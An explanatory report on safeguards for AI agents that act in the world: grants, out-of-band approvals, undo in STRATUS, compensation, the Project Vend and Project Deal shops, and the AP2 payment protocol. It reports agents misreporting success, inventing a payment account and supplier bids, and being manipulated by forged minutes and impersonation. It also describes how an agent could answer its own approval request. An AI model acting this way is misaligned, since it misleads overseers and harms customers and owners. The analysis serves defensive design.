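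Having ordinary software attach the key is safer than leaving it to the model. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The agent's own report is no safeguard either, since Li's agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

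### KedgeFlow

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe a system that combines most of these protections. Their example is an agent that wants to drain a server, which means taking it out of active service:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as draining test server 7 while its configuration is at version 12. From this point the proposal is fixed.
2. A controller that the agent cannot influence checks the proposal against policy and evidence, which may include a person's review. If it passes, the controller issues a signed grant that names the action, the target, the parameters, the caller and an expiry time. The grant carries an allowance for one use.
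3. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which controls access to the credentials for the servers. The gateway refuses if the grant has expired or the request differs from it in any way.
4. The gateway marks the allowance as used in a shared record. It does this in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.
5. The gateway obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy is still in force, and sends the request.
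6. The target checks its own condition, here that the server is still at version 12, in the same operation as the change.
7. The gateway records the result. If the response gets lost, it records "Unknown" and the allowance stays used.

He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim each allowance. They also prove that every request the gateway sends matches a grant, a successful claim and a later authorisation for that same attempt, even if an attacker controls the agent. The proofs assume that the controller issues grants honestly, that nobody restores an old copy of the shared record, and that every route to the servers passes through the gateway. A token left in a file, like the one in the PocketOS case, would provide a way around the gateway.

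The software passed all 58 of its tests. In one, exactly 82 of 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances succeeded. In another, 32 calls presented the same grant at once, and the target changed only once. After a response was lost, the gateway also refused a second call that presented the same grant under a new request number.

All of this ran on one computer with a simulated target and scripted identities and approvals. He and Yu have not tested real target systems, recovery from a crash, or whether a company could close every other route to its servers. KedgeFlow also doesn't coordinate separate grants. Suppose a service has three servers and needs two running, and two agents each get permission to drain a different one. Both grants are valid, but if both agents use them, only one server is left.

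The treasurer's reserve raises the same problem, because each payment is acceptable until the other settles. KedgeFlow could prevent the shortfall if the bank checked, as part of the transfer, that $4,000 would remain. The bank would find $7,000 in the account and refuse the transfer. If the bank doesn't offer conditional transfers, the gateway can only check the balance just before sending, and another payment may still settle between the check and the transfer.

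Keeping the allowance marked as used after a lost response prevents a second payment, but it can reduce authorization completeness. If the first request never arrived, the approved work remains undone until somebody establishes what happened and issues a new grant. If the target accepts idempotency keys, the gateway could safely resend the request and avoid much of this delay.

He and Yu also ran a test with a deliberately permissive policy. The controller issued a valid grant for a harmful change, and the gateway carried it out exactly as approved. The same would happen if a tired reviewer approved the wrong payment. Exact binding ensures the system does what somebody approved, so it can't correct a bad approval.

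### Approvals outside the agent's reach

An approval also does not provide oversight if the agent can give it to itself. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) compared four company platforms against three conditions in April 2026. The approval must travel through a channel outside the agent's environment, the agent must be unable to read or write to that channel, and the approver must prove their identity separately, for example with a code on a phone.

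None of the four platforms met all three conditions. Microsoft Copilot Studio came closest to meeting the first, because it can send the request by email, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read. Amazon's Bedrock enforces some policies outside the agent's code, where the agent cannot bypass them, but its confirmations come back through the agent's own session. Salesforce Agentforce and Google Vertex AI met none of the conditions. Mouzouni relied on published descriptions, did not test the platforms, and was proposing a competing design.

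Google's ADK documentation supports the finding. A developer can route the approval request through email or chat, but the answer still comes back as a message to the agent's session. *I-HITL* (2026) similarly criticizes research designs and standards, which often call for human approval without specifying how it reaches the service that carries out the action.

The technology for a separate channel already exists. Auth0, which sells login systems, uses a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends a request, and the user approves or denies it on another trusted device, typically a phone. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, says its gateway supports the same standard for high-risk operations, so Salesforce customers may now have an option that Mouzouni's comparison did not cover.

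A second device may not be necessary. In the tests in *Approve What, Exactly?*, it had no measurable benefit over a confirmation screen that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. Using a different channel also doesn't help if the agent has access to it. For example, an agent that manages a treasurer's inbox could answer an approval request emailed to the treasurer.

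## STRATUS: undoing an agent's changes

Even an approval that is exact, current and safe from tampering by the agent can authorise a mistake, so the company has to be able to reverse the action. STRATUS, a research system whose AI agents repair failures in cloud services, uses reversal as its main safeguard. Its agents change a running service without asking for approval, and the system undoes any group of changes that leaves the service worse. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) define this condition, prove what follows from it, and report how often repairs succeed with and without undo.

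### Transactional no-regression

STRATUS has four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails.

Chen and colleagues call their safety condition transactional no-regression. A transaction here is a group of commands that the system keeps or reverses as a whole. To decide which, STRATUS gives each state s of the service a severity score:

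μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time) and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair then has three steps:

1. STRATUS records the state before the first command, s_pre.
2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands, which leave the service in state s_post.
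3. STRATUS keeps the changes if the service has not crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores s_pre.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while a program is shut down, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and severity rises to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, which brings severity back to 15.

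The proof is by induction. Let b be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. Reading doesn't change severity, a transaction that STRATUS keeps ends with severity no higher than when it began, and reversing a transaction returns severity to its starting value. Severity can therefore rise above b during a transaction, but not between transactions. The paper calls these intermediate values hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers may well notice a severity of 30.

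The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that each transaction has a limited length. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock on its own agents. The lock wouldn't stop a human engineer from fixing something during a transaction, and the undo agent could then erase the engineer's fix along with the failed repair.

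The guarantee also covers only what μ measures. If the mitigation agent switched off a nightly backup, there might be no alert for weeks, and STRATUS would keep the change.

### How STRATUS records and runs undo steps

It is reasonable to assume here that changes can be undone exactly, largely because of Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running cloud services. Operators declare the state they want, such as three copies of a program at version 8, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the service until it matches. STRATUS can undo a change by declaring the old state again.

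Each time an agent makes a change, STRATUS saves the command and the affected object's earlier state on a stack, a list from which the newest entry is removed first. In the paper's example, the agent deletes a running copy of a program and then edits the settings of a location service twice. The undo agent works through the stack without making any choices of its own, reversing the second edit, then the first, then the deletion.

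STRATUS rejects an action that has no undo step, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. This has much the same effect as the delayed deletion that Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident. STRATUS also blocks chains of shell commands, because nobody could check every combination in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo still isn't possible for some application data and for interactions with outside systems.

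### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% solved | 50.0% solved |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying a repair helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. A failed repair tended to leave the service in a worse state, and without the undo, the next attempt started from that state.

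Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench. In eight of its problems, the simulated fault did not persist after a restart, so the agent could clear it by restarting the affected programs. Chen and colleagues note that restarting programs may not fix real faults such as a lasting misconfiguration or broken hardware.

The measured benefit of undo therefore amounts to six problems in one benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably find the right repair in fewer attempts. Undo might then add less to the success rate, but it would still limit the damage from a wrong repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, finds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

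### Why most business actions are harder to undo

Kubernetes can restore an old state because it controls the objects it describes. A company has no such control over its suppliers and customers. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent reversing the change can write that state back without anyone else's help.
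- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They sorted 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the most harmless class, 115 fell into the least reversible one. These are draft judgements. A reviewer working with AI assistance gave the same class in only 75 of 148 cases, and mostly chose a less reversible one in the rest. The figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's sample.

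Database researchers dealt with part of this problem in the 1980s. A conventional database transaction can hold on to records until it finishes, so one that takes hours keeps everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting long transactions into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction T takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction C that can make up for it later. If the third step fails, the system runs

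T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The database guarantees that either every step finishes or the compensating transactions run.

Compensation is weaker than undo. A refund leaves a charge and a repayment on the customer's statement, and the customer doesn't have the money in between. Other people can also see and use the result of T₁ before C₁ runs.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its software logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as `cancelFlight` for `bookFlight`. If a booking fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software runs the paired tools in reverse order. But if it finds no reversing tool, it assumes the original had no side effects, which is less safe than STRATUS's rule of refusing actions that have no reversing tool.

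### A bank account, an order and an email

Suppose an employee at a furniture maker asks an agent to update Northfield Timber's bank details and order $12,000 of oak from the company. The agent confuses Northfield with another supplier, Northgate. It enters Northfield's account number in Northgate's record, places the order with Northgate and emails Northgate a confirmation that includes the account number.

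| Action | Remedy | Conditions | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the bank details | Write the old number back | The company kept the old number, nobody has edited it since, and no payment has gone out | An entry in the record's history |
| Issue the purchase order | Cancel it | The terms allow it, or Northgate agrees | A cancellation fee, or oak that Northgate has already cut |
| Email the confirmation | Send a correction | None | Northgate knows Northfield's account number and may have acted on the email |

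The first remedy also has a deadline. If the company pays its suppliers at 5 p.m. and somebody notices the error at 4 p.m., restoring the old number solves the problem. By 6 p.m. the company may have paid Northgate's latest invoice into Northfield's account, and would then have to ask Northfield to return the money.

For the same reason, strict reverse order is not always best. The company would have to send the correction and cancel the order before restoring the bank details, even though the restoration is the most urgent step and doesn't depend on the other two.

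Compensation also needs permission, so if the company revokes the agent's access as soon as it discovers the mistake, the agent can no longer cancel the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy permitting an action should also permit its compensation. Alternatively, the company can have a separate program or an employee cancel the order.

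### Why the irreversible step belongs last

Suppose the purchasing system rejects the order because the budget has run out. If the agent sent the email first, Northgate has a confirmation of an order that doesn't exist. If the agent left the email until last, the company only has to restore the account number, and Northgate never hears about the order.

If a step fails, the company has to reverse every step before it. The irreversible step should therefore run only after all the others have succeeded.

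An approval gate belongs directly before that step, where Bindschaedler and colleagues place theirs. By then the reviewer can see the actual account number, the order and the finished email, rather than a plan for them. A reviewer who knows the suppliers has a fair chance of noticing the wrong name. If the reviewer refuses, the software cancels the order and restores the old number. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so the reviewer can inspect those too.

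In this example, the company would do better to put the gate earlier, because issuing the order already tells Northgate about it. The agent could prepare the order as a draft and enter the new bank details as a pending change that the 5 p.m. payments don't use. The company would then control everything that happens before the gate. After approval, the software would apply the new bank details, then issue the order, then send the email.

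*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of holding back an email. The Atomix software intercepts the agent's request to send, tells the agent that the email is queued, and releases it only when the whole group of actions can go ahead. The paper reports 500 trials in which the software should have abandoned the work, for example because a tool had failed or a check had rejected the result. With compensation alone, 400 of the 500 emails were sent. With Atomix, none were, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid trials.

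Two older methods also let out no emails when the researchers set them up for the email tool, so holding the message back matters more than which software does it. Correct labels also matter, because when Mohammadi and colleagues misclassified the email, the software did not hold it back and 300 of the 500 emails went out.

Only one step can be last, so if a job includes two irreversible steps, such as an email and a bank transfer, the second may fail after the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software between the agent and its tools can rule this out. To prevent this, the email service and the bank would both have to support a shared commitment, in which each prepares its part and neither acts until both are ready.

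### Acting first and checking afterwards

If a company can undo most of what an agent does, it may not need to approve each action beforehand. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that agents act first and people check the result. They argue that the result is often easier to judge than the code or command that produced it. For example, a person who can't read a database command may notice that half the customer list is missing.

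GoEX is a program that carries out agents' actions under this arrangement, with two protections. The first is undo. For databases, the user can choose between two forms of it:

- **Reversal:** a language model writes a second command that reverses the first, and GoEX tests the pair on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working, but the reversing command may be wrong.
- **Versioning:** GoEX leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. The undo is then reliable, but other users may have to wait, which is the problem that sagas were meant to solve.

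The second protection, damage confinement, is for actions that GoEX can't undo, such as sending emails. It limits which services the agent can use for a task. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. Their crude version looks for the name of a service in the user's request and supplies only that service's credentials. A request that mentions Slack gives the agent access to Slack but doesn't limit what it can post there.

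Weak approvals, like those in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, are a reason to take the proposal seriously. But GoEX is a design, and Patil and colleagues did not test whether people catch more errors by looking at results. They also concede that for some work, such as an audit report, people may need to check the process.

The main difficulty is that other people may rely on a change before anyone checks it. Northgate, for example, may have already started cutting the oak. One of the paper's examples of undo is deleting a message sent in Slack, but colleagues may have already read the message and acted on it.

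A technically perfect undo can also do harm when people have relied on the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The third merged the versions, which preserved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

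Checking afterwards is therefore reasonable for work that stays inside the company and that someone will inspect soon, such as a draft, a new branch of code or a batch of internal labels. It is reasonable for a change to a supplier's bank details only if someone checks the change before the next payment run.

The reviewer also has to check the records. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models routine database tasks that contained hazards. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it reached its step limit before reporting.

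### Measurements of recovery in 2026

Researchers have designed many rollback systems but seldom measured how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, covered 435 works. Only 27 of them dealt with rollback, and the survey found no shared benchmark for comparing the main designs.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark built from simulated business software, including customer records, payments, messaging and support tickets. Each task is run twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks normally. One fault, which mainly tests safe retries, loses the confirmation of a completed change. The models recovered from it in 46.7% of the cases they could complete without the fault.

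A fault in the middle of a change is closer to the problem that sagas address. Sah and colleagues tested recovery from such faults on four technical tasks, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The agents never recovered with simple retries, idempotency keys or a log kept on the agent's side. Checking the state before retrying worked in 25.9% of cases, all in the cloud deployment task, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a task using git, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that the agent had no suitable way to remove.

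The benchmark tested these agents without compensating actions, so it doesn't show how well compensation works or what happens when a compensating action fails.

Mohammadi and colleagues included compensation in their test of retail customer service tasks, in which 30% of tool calls had faults. Compensation alone was one of six methods that finished between 0% and 7% of tasks cleanly. Atomix, which combines compensation with retries and protection against duplicates, finished 57%. Replaying the work from a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but in the email test it let 200 of the 500 invalid messages go out. The researchers tested each method on only 30 tasks and deliberately set an extreme fault rate.

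For databases, recovery depended heavily on what the company had set up in advance. With default settings, Kaya and colleagues found no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials ended in such a loss. The MySQL figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have helped to rebuild the data. Across all the databases, more than half of the trials with losses lost only a backup copy of the orders table.

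They also ran scripted mistakes, with no AI model involved, on four relational databases, including MySQL and SQLite. Each vendor's minimum documented backup setup restored all the protected data.

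## Project Vend: an agent that buys and sells

Unlike a deleted table, money lost on an underpriced sale can't be restored from a backup. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop for real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money in the first phase and did much better in the second. Many of its costly decisions were ones it had the power to make, such as agreeing to a discount.

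### What Claudius could do itself

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Claudius could search the web for products, decide what to stock, set prices at the checkout and negotiate with customers on Slack. It couldn't order directly from an outside supplier. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius wasn't told that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. A person was therefore involved in every purchase, but Claudius could make promises to customers without anyone's approval.

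### Losses in the first phase

Customers used Slack to ask for discounts, and Claudius granted them, sometimes after it had quoted a price. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff because staff made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

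The shop's biggest loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send money to a Venmo account it had made up.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines at several companies, none of which had made a meaningful profit. During a "happy hour" promotion, one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders.

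In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The shop had no MacBooks, and nobody lost any money because the person who had to make the final purchase didn't buy them. This check covered only items the shop still had to buy, so it didn't protect goods already in the fridge.

### New tools, required procedures and an AI chief executive

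Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got a customer records system, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers, so that a person would check each purchase.

Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise.

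The most unusual addition was Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. It set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. Anthropic reported these figures for the period after Seymour arrived:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
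| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Over 100 denied, about eight times as many approved |

Seymour therefore approved about 89% of the requests. Granting one cost the shop money, unlike approving a routine edit in Claude Code. It is unlikely that eight in nine customers had a fair complaint, though some surely did.

The fall in discounts may also overstate the improvement. A shop that gave 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $15 each month would give up $450. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $510. Anthropic hasn't published the amounts needed for the real calculation. Weeks with a negative profit margin did largely disappear, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Seymour.

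### Deals outside the agents' authority

An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance. Seymour proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle any difference from the agreed price in cash. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if it fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop the same amount. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

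When a colleague reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that colleague as a security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. Claudius replied that the chief executive, Seymour, would have to approve the hire, which was little protection given Seymour's response to the onion contract. In both cases, the effective check was a colleague who happened to read the conversation and spoke up.

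Customers could also interfere with the approval system. Before Seymour took office, Claudius held a vote on the new chief executive's name, and an employee called Mihir was declared chief executive instead. The project's staff had to take back control.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which nearly 70 journalists tried to outwit both versions of the system. In the first version, a reporter had to approve each purchase, but a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine still arrived, and Claudius gave them away. The reporter evidently approved them, perhaps because the test was meant to show what would happen.

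The second version included another agent, Seymour, which had the power to approve, and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 by itself. A journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's approval power and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius reported a likely fraud, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a named person. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the minutes and everything became free.

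### Why a spending limit would have prevented little

A spending limit applies when money leaves the account. Many of the agents' mistakes cost nothing at that moment:

| Mistake | Would an $80 limit per order stop it? | A control that might |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a PlayStation 5 | Yes | The limit itself |
| Selling cubes below cost | Only if the purchase exceeded $80 | A minimum price at the checkout |
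| Discounts and free items | No | A minimum price after discounts |
| Inventing a payment account | No | Payment details that the agent can't change |
| Selling $50 of credit for $1 | No | A cap on credit, and a ban on selling it below face value |
| Agreeing to the onion contract | No | Human approval for any new kind of contract |

If an agent buys cubes for $60 each and sells them for $45, the shop loses $300 after 20 sales, even though each purchase is within the limit and the agent has permission to set prices. So a signed purchase limit can prove that the principal permitted an order of that size, but not that the terms were good.

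A better rule for a shop is that, on every sale,

p − d − r ≥ c

where p is the listed price, d the discount, r any refund or credit and c the cost of the item. Ordinary software could enforce this at the checkout. Seymour's margin rule was only an instruction to another agent, and even if Claudius had followed it exactly, a refund could have wiped out the margin afterwards. A real shop would need exceptions for faulty goods, and customers would then try to talk the agent into those. A weekly cap on exceptions would at least limit the loss.

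Price rules don't stop an agent from buying useless things at a fair price. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of a café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

### Which change helped

Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes, and found that better instructions reduced unwise discounts. It also credits Clothius, partly because the separate roles let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. These are reasonable judgements by people who watched the shop daily, but the published data can't confirm them because Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions over the same months and also opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases had no clear boundary.

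Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which alone would have reduced discounts. The newsroom test suggests that this mattered, because the newer model and the chief executive gave way again when they faced a new group of determined customers.

To measure what Seymour contributed, Anthropic would have had to run similar shops at the same time, assign a chief executive to some of them at random, and compare total concessions as well as discounts. It could have tested the research procedure the same way.

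### A supervisor with the worker's faults

Claudius and Seymour ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund says that Seymour began as a strict manager but would allow an exception when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, and that after more discussion the two would reach the same view. His co-founder Lukas Petersson suspects that as the agents' own messages filled their working context, they fell back on their training as helpful assistants.

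The chance that a bad deal goes through is

P(worker proposes it) × P(supervisor approves it, given that the worker proposed it)

Suppose Claudius proposes a bad deal in 10% of cases, and a supervisor misses 10% of bad deals. If the two err independently, 1% of cases end in a bad deal. If the supervisor shares the weakness that led Claudius to propose the bad deals and approves 80% of them, 8% of cases end in a bad deal.

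Switching to another company's model probably helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. A larger panel of AI reviewers has the same weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging removes errors peculiar to one reviewer, but not those caused by all of them responding to the same misleading feature.

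A supervisor on the same model may still be worth using. It costs little to run, can check every request, and has a different task from an agent trying to please a customer. Seymour refused more than 100 concessions, and the newsroom agents initially recognised that the minutes were forged. The supervisor would probably do better if, like Claude Code's classifier, it never saw the worker's arguments, and if it judged each request using only the cost, the price and the customer's refund history.

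A supervisor can also hinder the agent it oversees. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors on recorded runs by other agents. The supervisors raised false alarms in 21 of the 149 cases in which the agent had succeeded (14%).

### The shop and its successors in 2026

By mid-2026 Claudius and Seymour were running on a newer Sonnet model. According to Backlund, Claudius had become better at avoiding low prices and no longer needed Seymour for that. Seymour handled new projects, and Claudius handled daily requests. The agents could also make purchases themselves on sites such as Amazon. Seymour once sent Claudius a Slack message telling it not to buy an item. Claudius had already started the checkout, which wasn't connected to Slack, and read the message only after it had paid.

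Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports Petersson's view that humans could hardly run the vending business better. He gave no accounts to support this. In Fortune's trial with about 25 staff, an Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

Andon Labs has also opened a full shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that Luna's initial $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 in about five months, and that people still had to approve its decisions. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of its own policy, which it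 had forgotten.

Newer models can also err in the opposite direction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a then-record average balance of $11,182 in a simulated vending business. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A minimum price would not help a customer whose refund the agent withholds, so the company has to check complaints as well as margins.

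### Project Deal: bad terms that nobody notices

In the shop, colleagues could see that a free PlayStation was a mistake. Smaller losses are harder to notice, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found when agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated on Slack for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. Anthropic says it does not think companies should deploy agents this way.

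The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment makes the model's effect much clearer than it was in the shop.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. The average price differences may be somewhat overstated, because Anthropic could compare only completed sales and Opus may have found better opportunities.

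Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. These ratings give no sign that people with Haiku recognised their disadvantage. Of 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, because the result is consistent with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a strong one for Opus.

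Instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Agents told to bargain aggressively got no clear advantage in price or number of sales.

An approval prompt might not have helped these people either. The seller of the bicycle could have read "$38 for a broken bicycle", thought it reasonable and clicked Approve. To notice the loss, the seller would have needed something to compare the price with, such as a second offer or recent prices for similar bicycles. A company whose agent buys supplies can require competing quotes for orders above a certain amount and have someone else price a sample of the smaller ones.

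## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed permission to buy

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. A person signs a digital statement, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against the mandate before any money moves. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 is for purchases from sellers who know nothing about the agent or the person behind it, unlike Project Vend, where Claudius could at first buy only through Andon Labs' staff, who knew what the shop was for.

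### What a card payment proves

A card payment shows that the card was valid and that the issuer approved the amount, but not that anybody told an agent to make the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

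The retailer in this example accepted a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Fortune points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence that covers all the companies involved in a purchase. AP2 is meant to provide such evidence.

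### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | What it does | Who might play it in a software renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, builds the basket and makes the purchase | The company's purchasing agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandate to a person and obtains a signature | An approval screen in the purchasing software |
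| Merchant | Signs the basket and checks that the agent may buy it | The software supplier |
| Credential provider | Holds the means of payment and releases a payment token | The company's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment | The supplier's payment company |

A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface, the screen where the person reviews and signs for a purchase. That screen has to run on ordinary, predictable code so that a manipulated model can't show the person one purchase and get a signature for another. The other roles must also run their checks in ordinary code, even if the merchant uses a chatbot to talk to the agent.

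AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases these rules on the assumptions that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that any agent, including the user's own, could be an attacker. The protection is weaker if one organisation plays several roles, which AP2 allows, because a provider that runs the agent, the approval screen and the wallet could make the same mistake in all three.

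### How a hash ties the payment to one basket

AP2 uses two mandates because the merchant and the payment companies need different information. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network.

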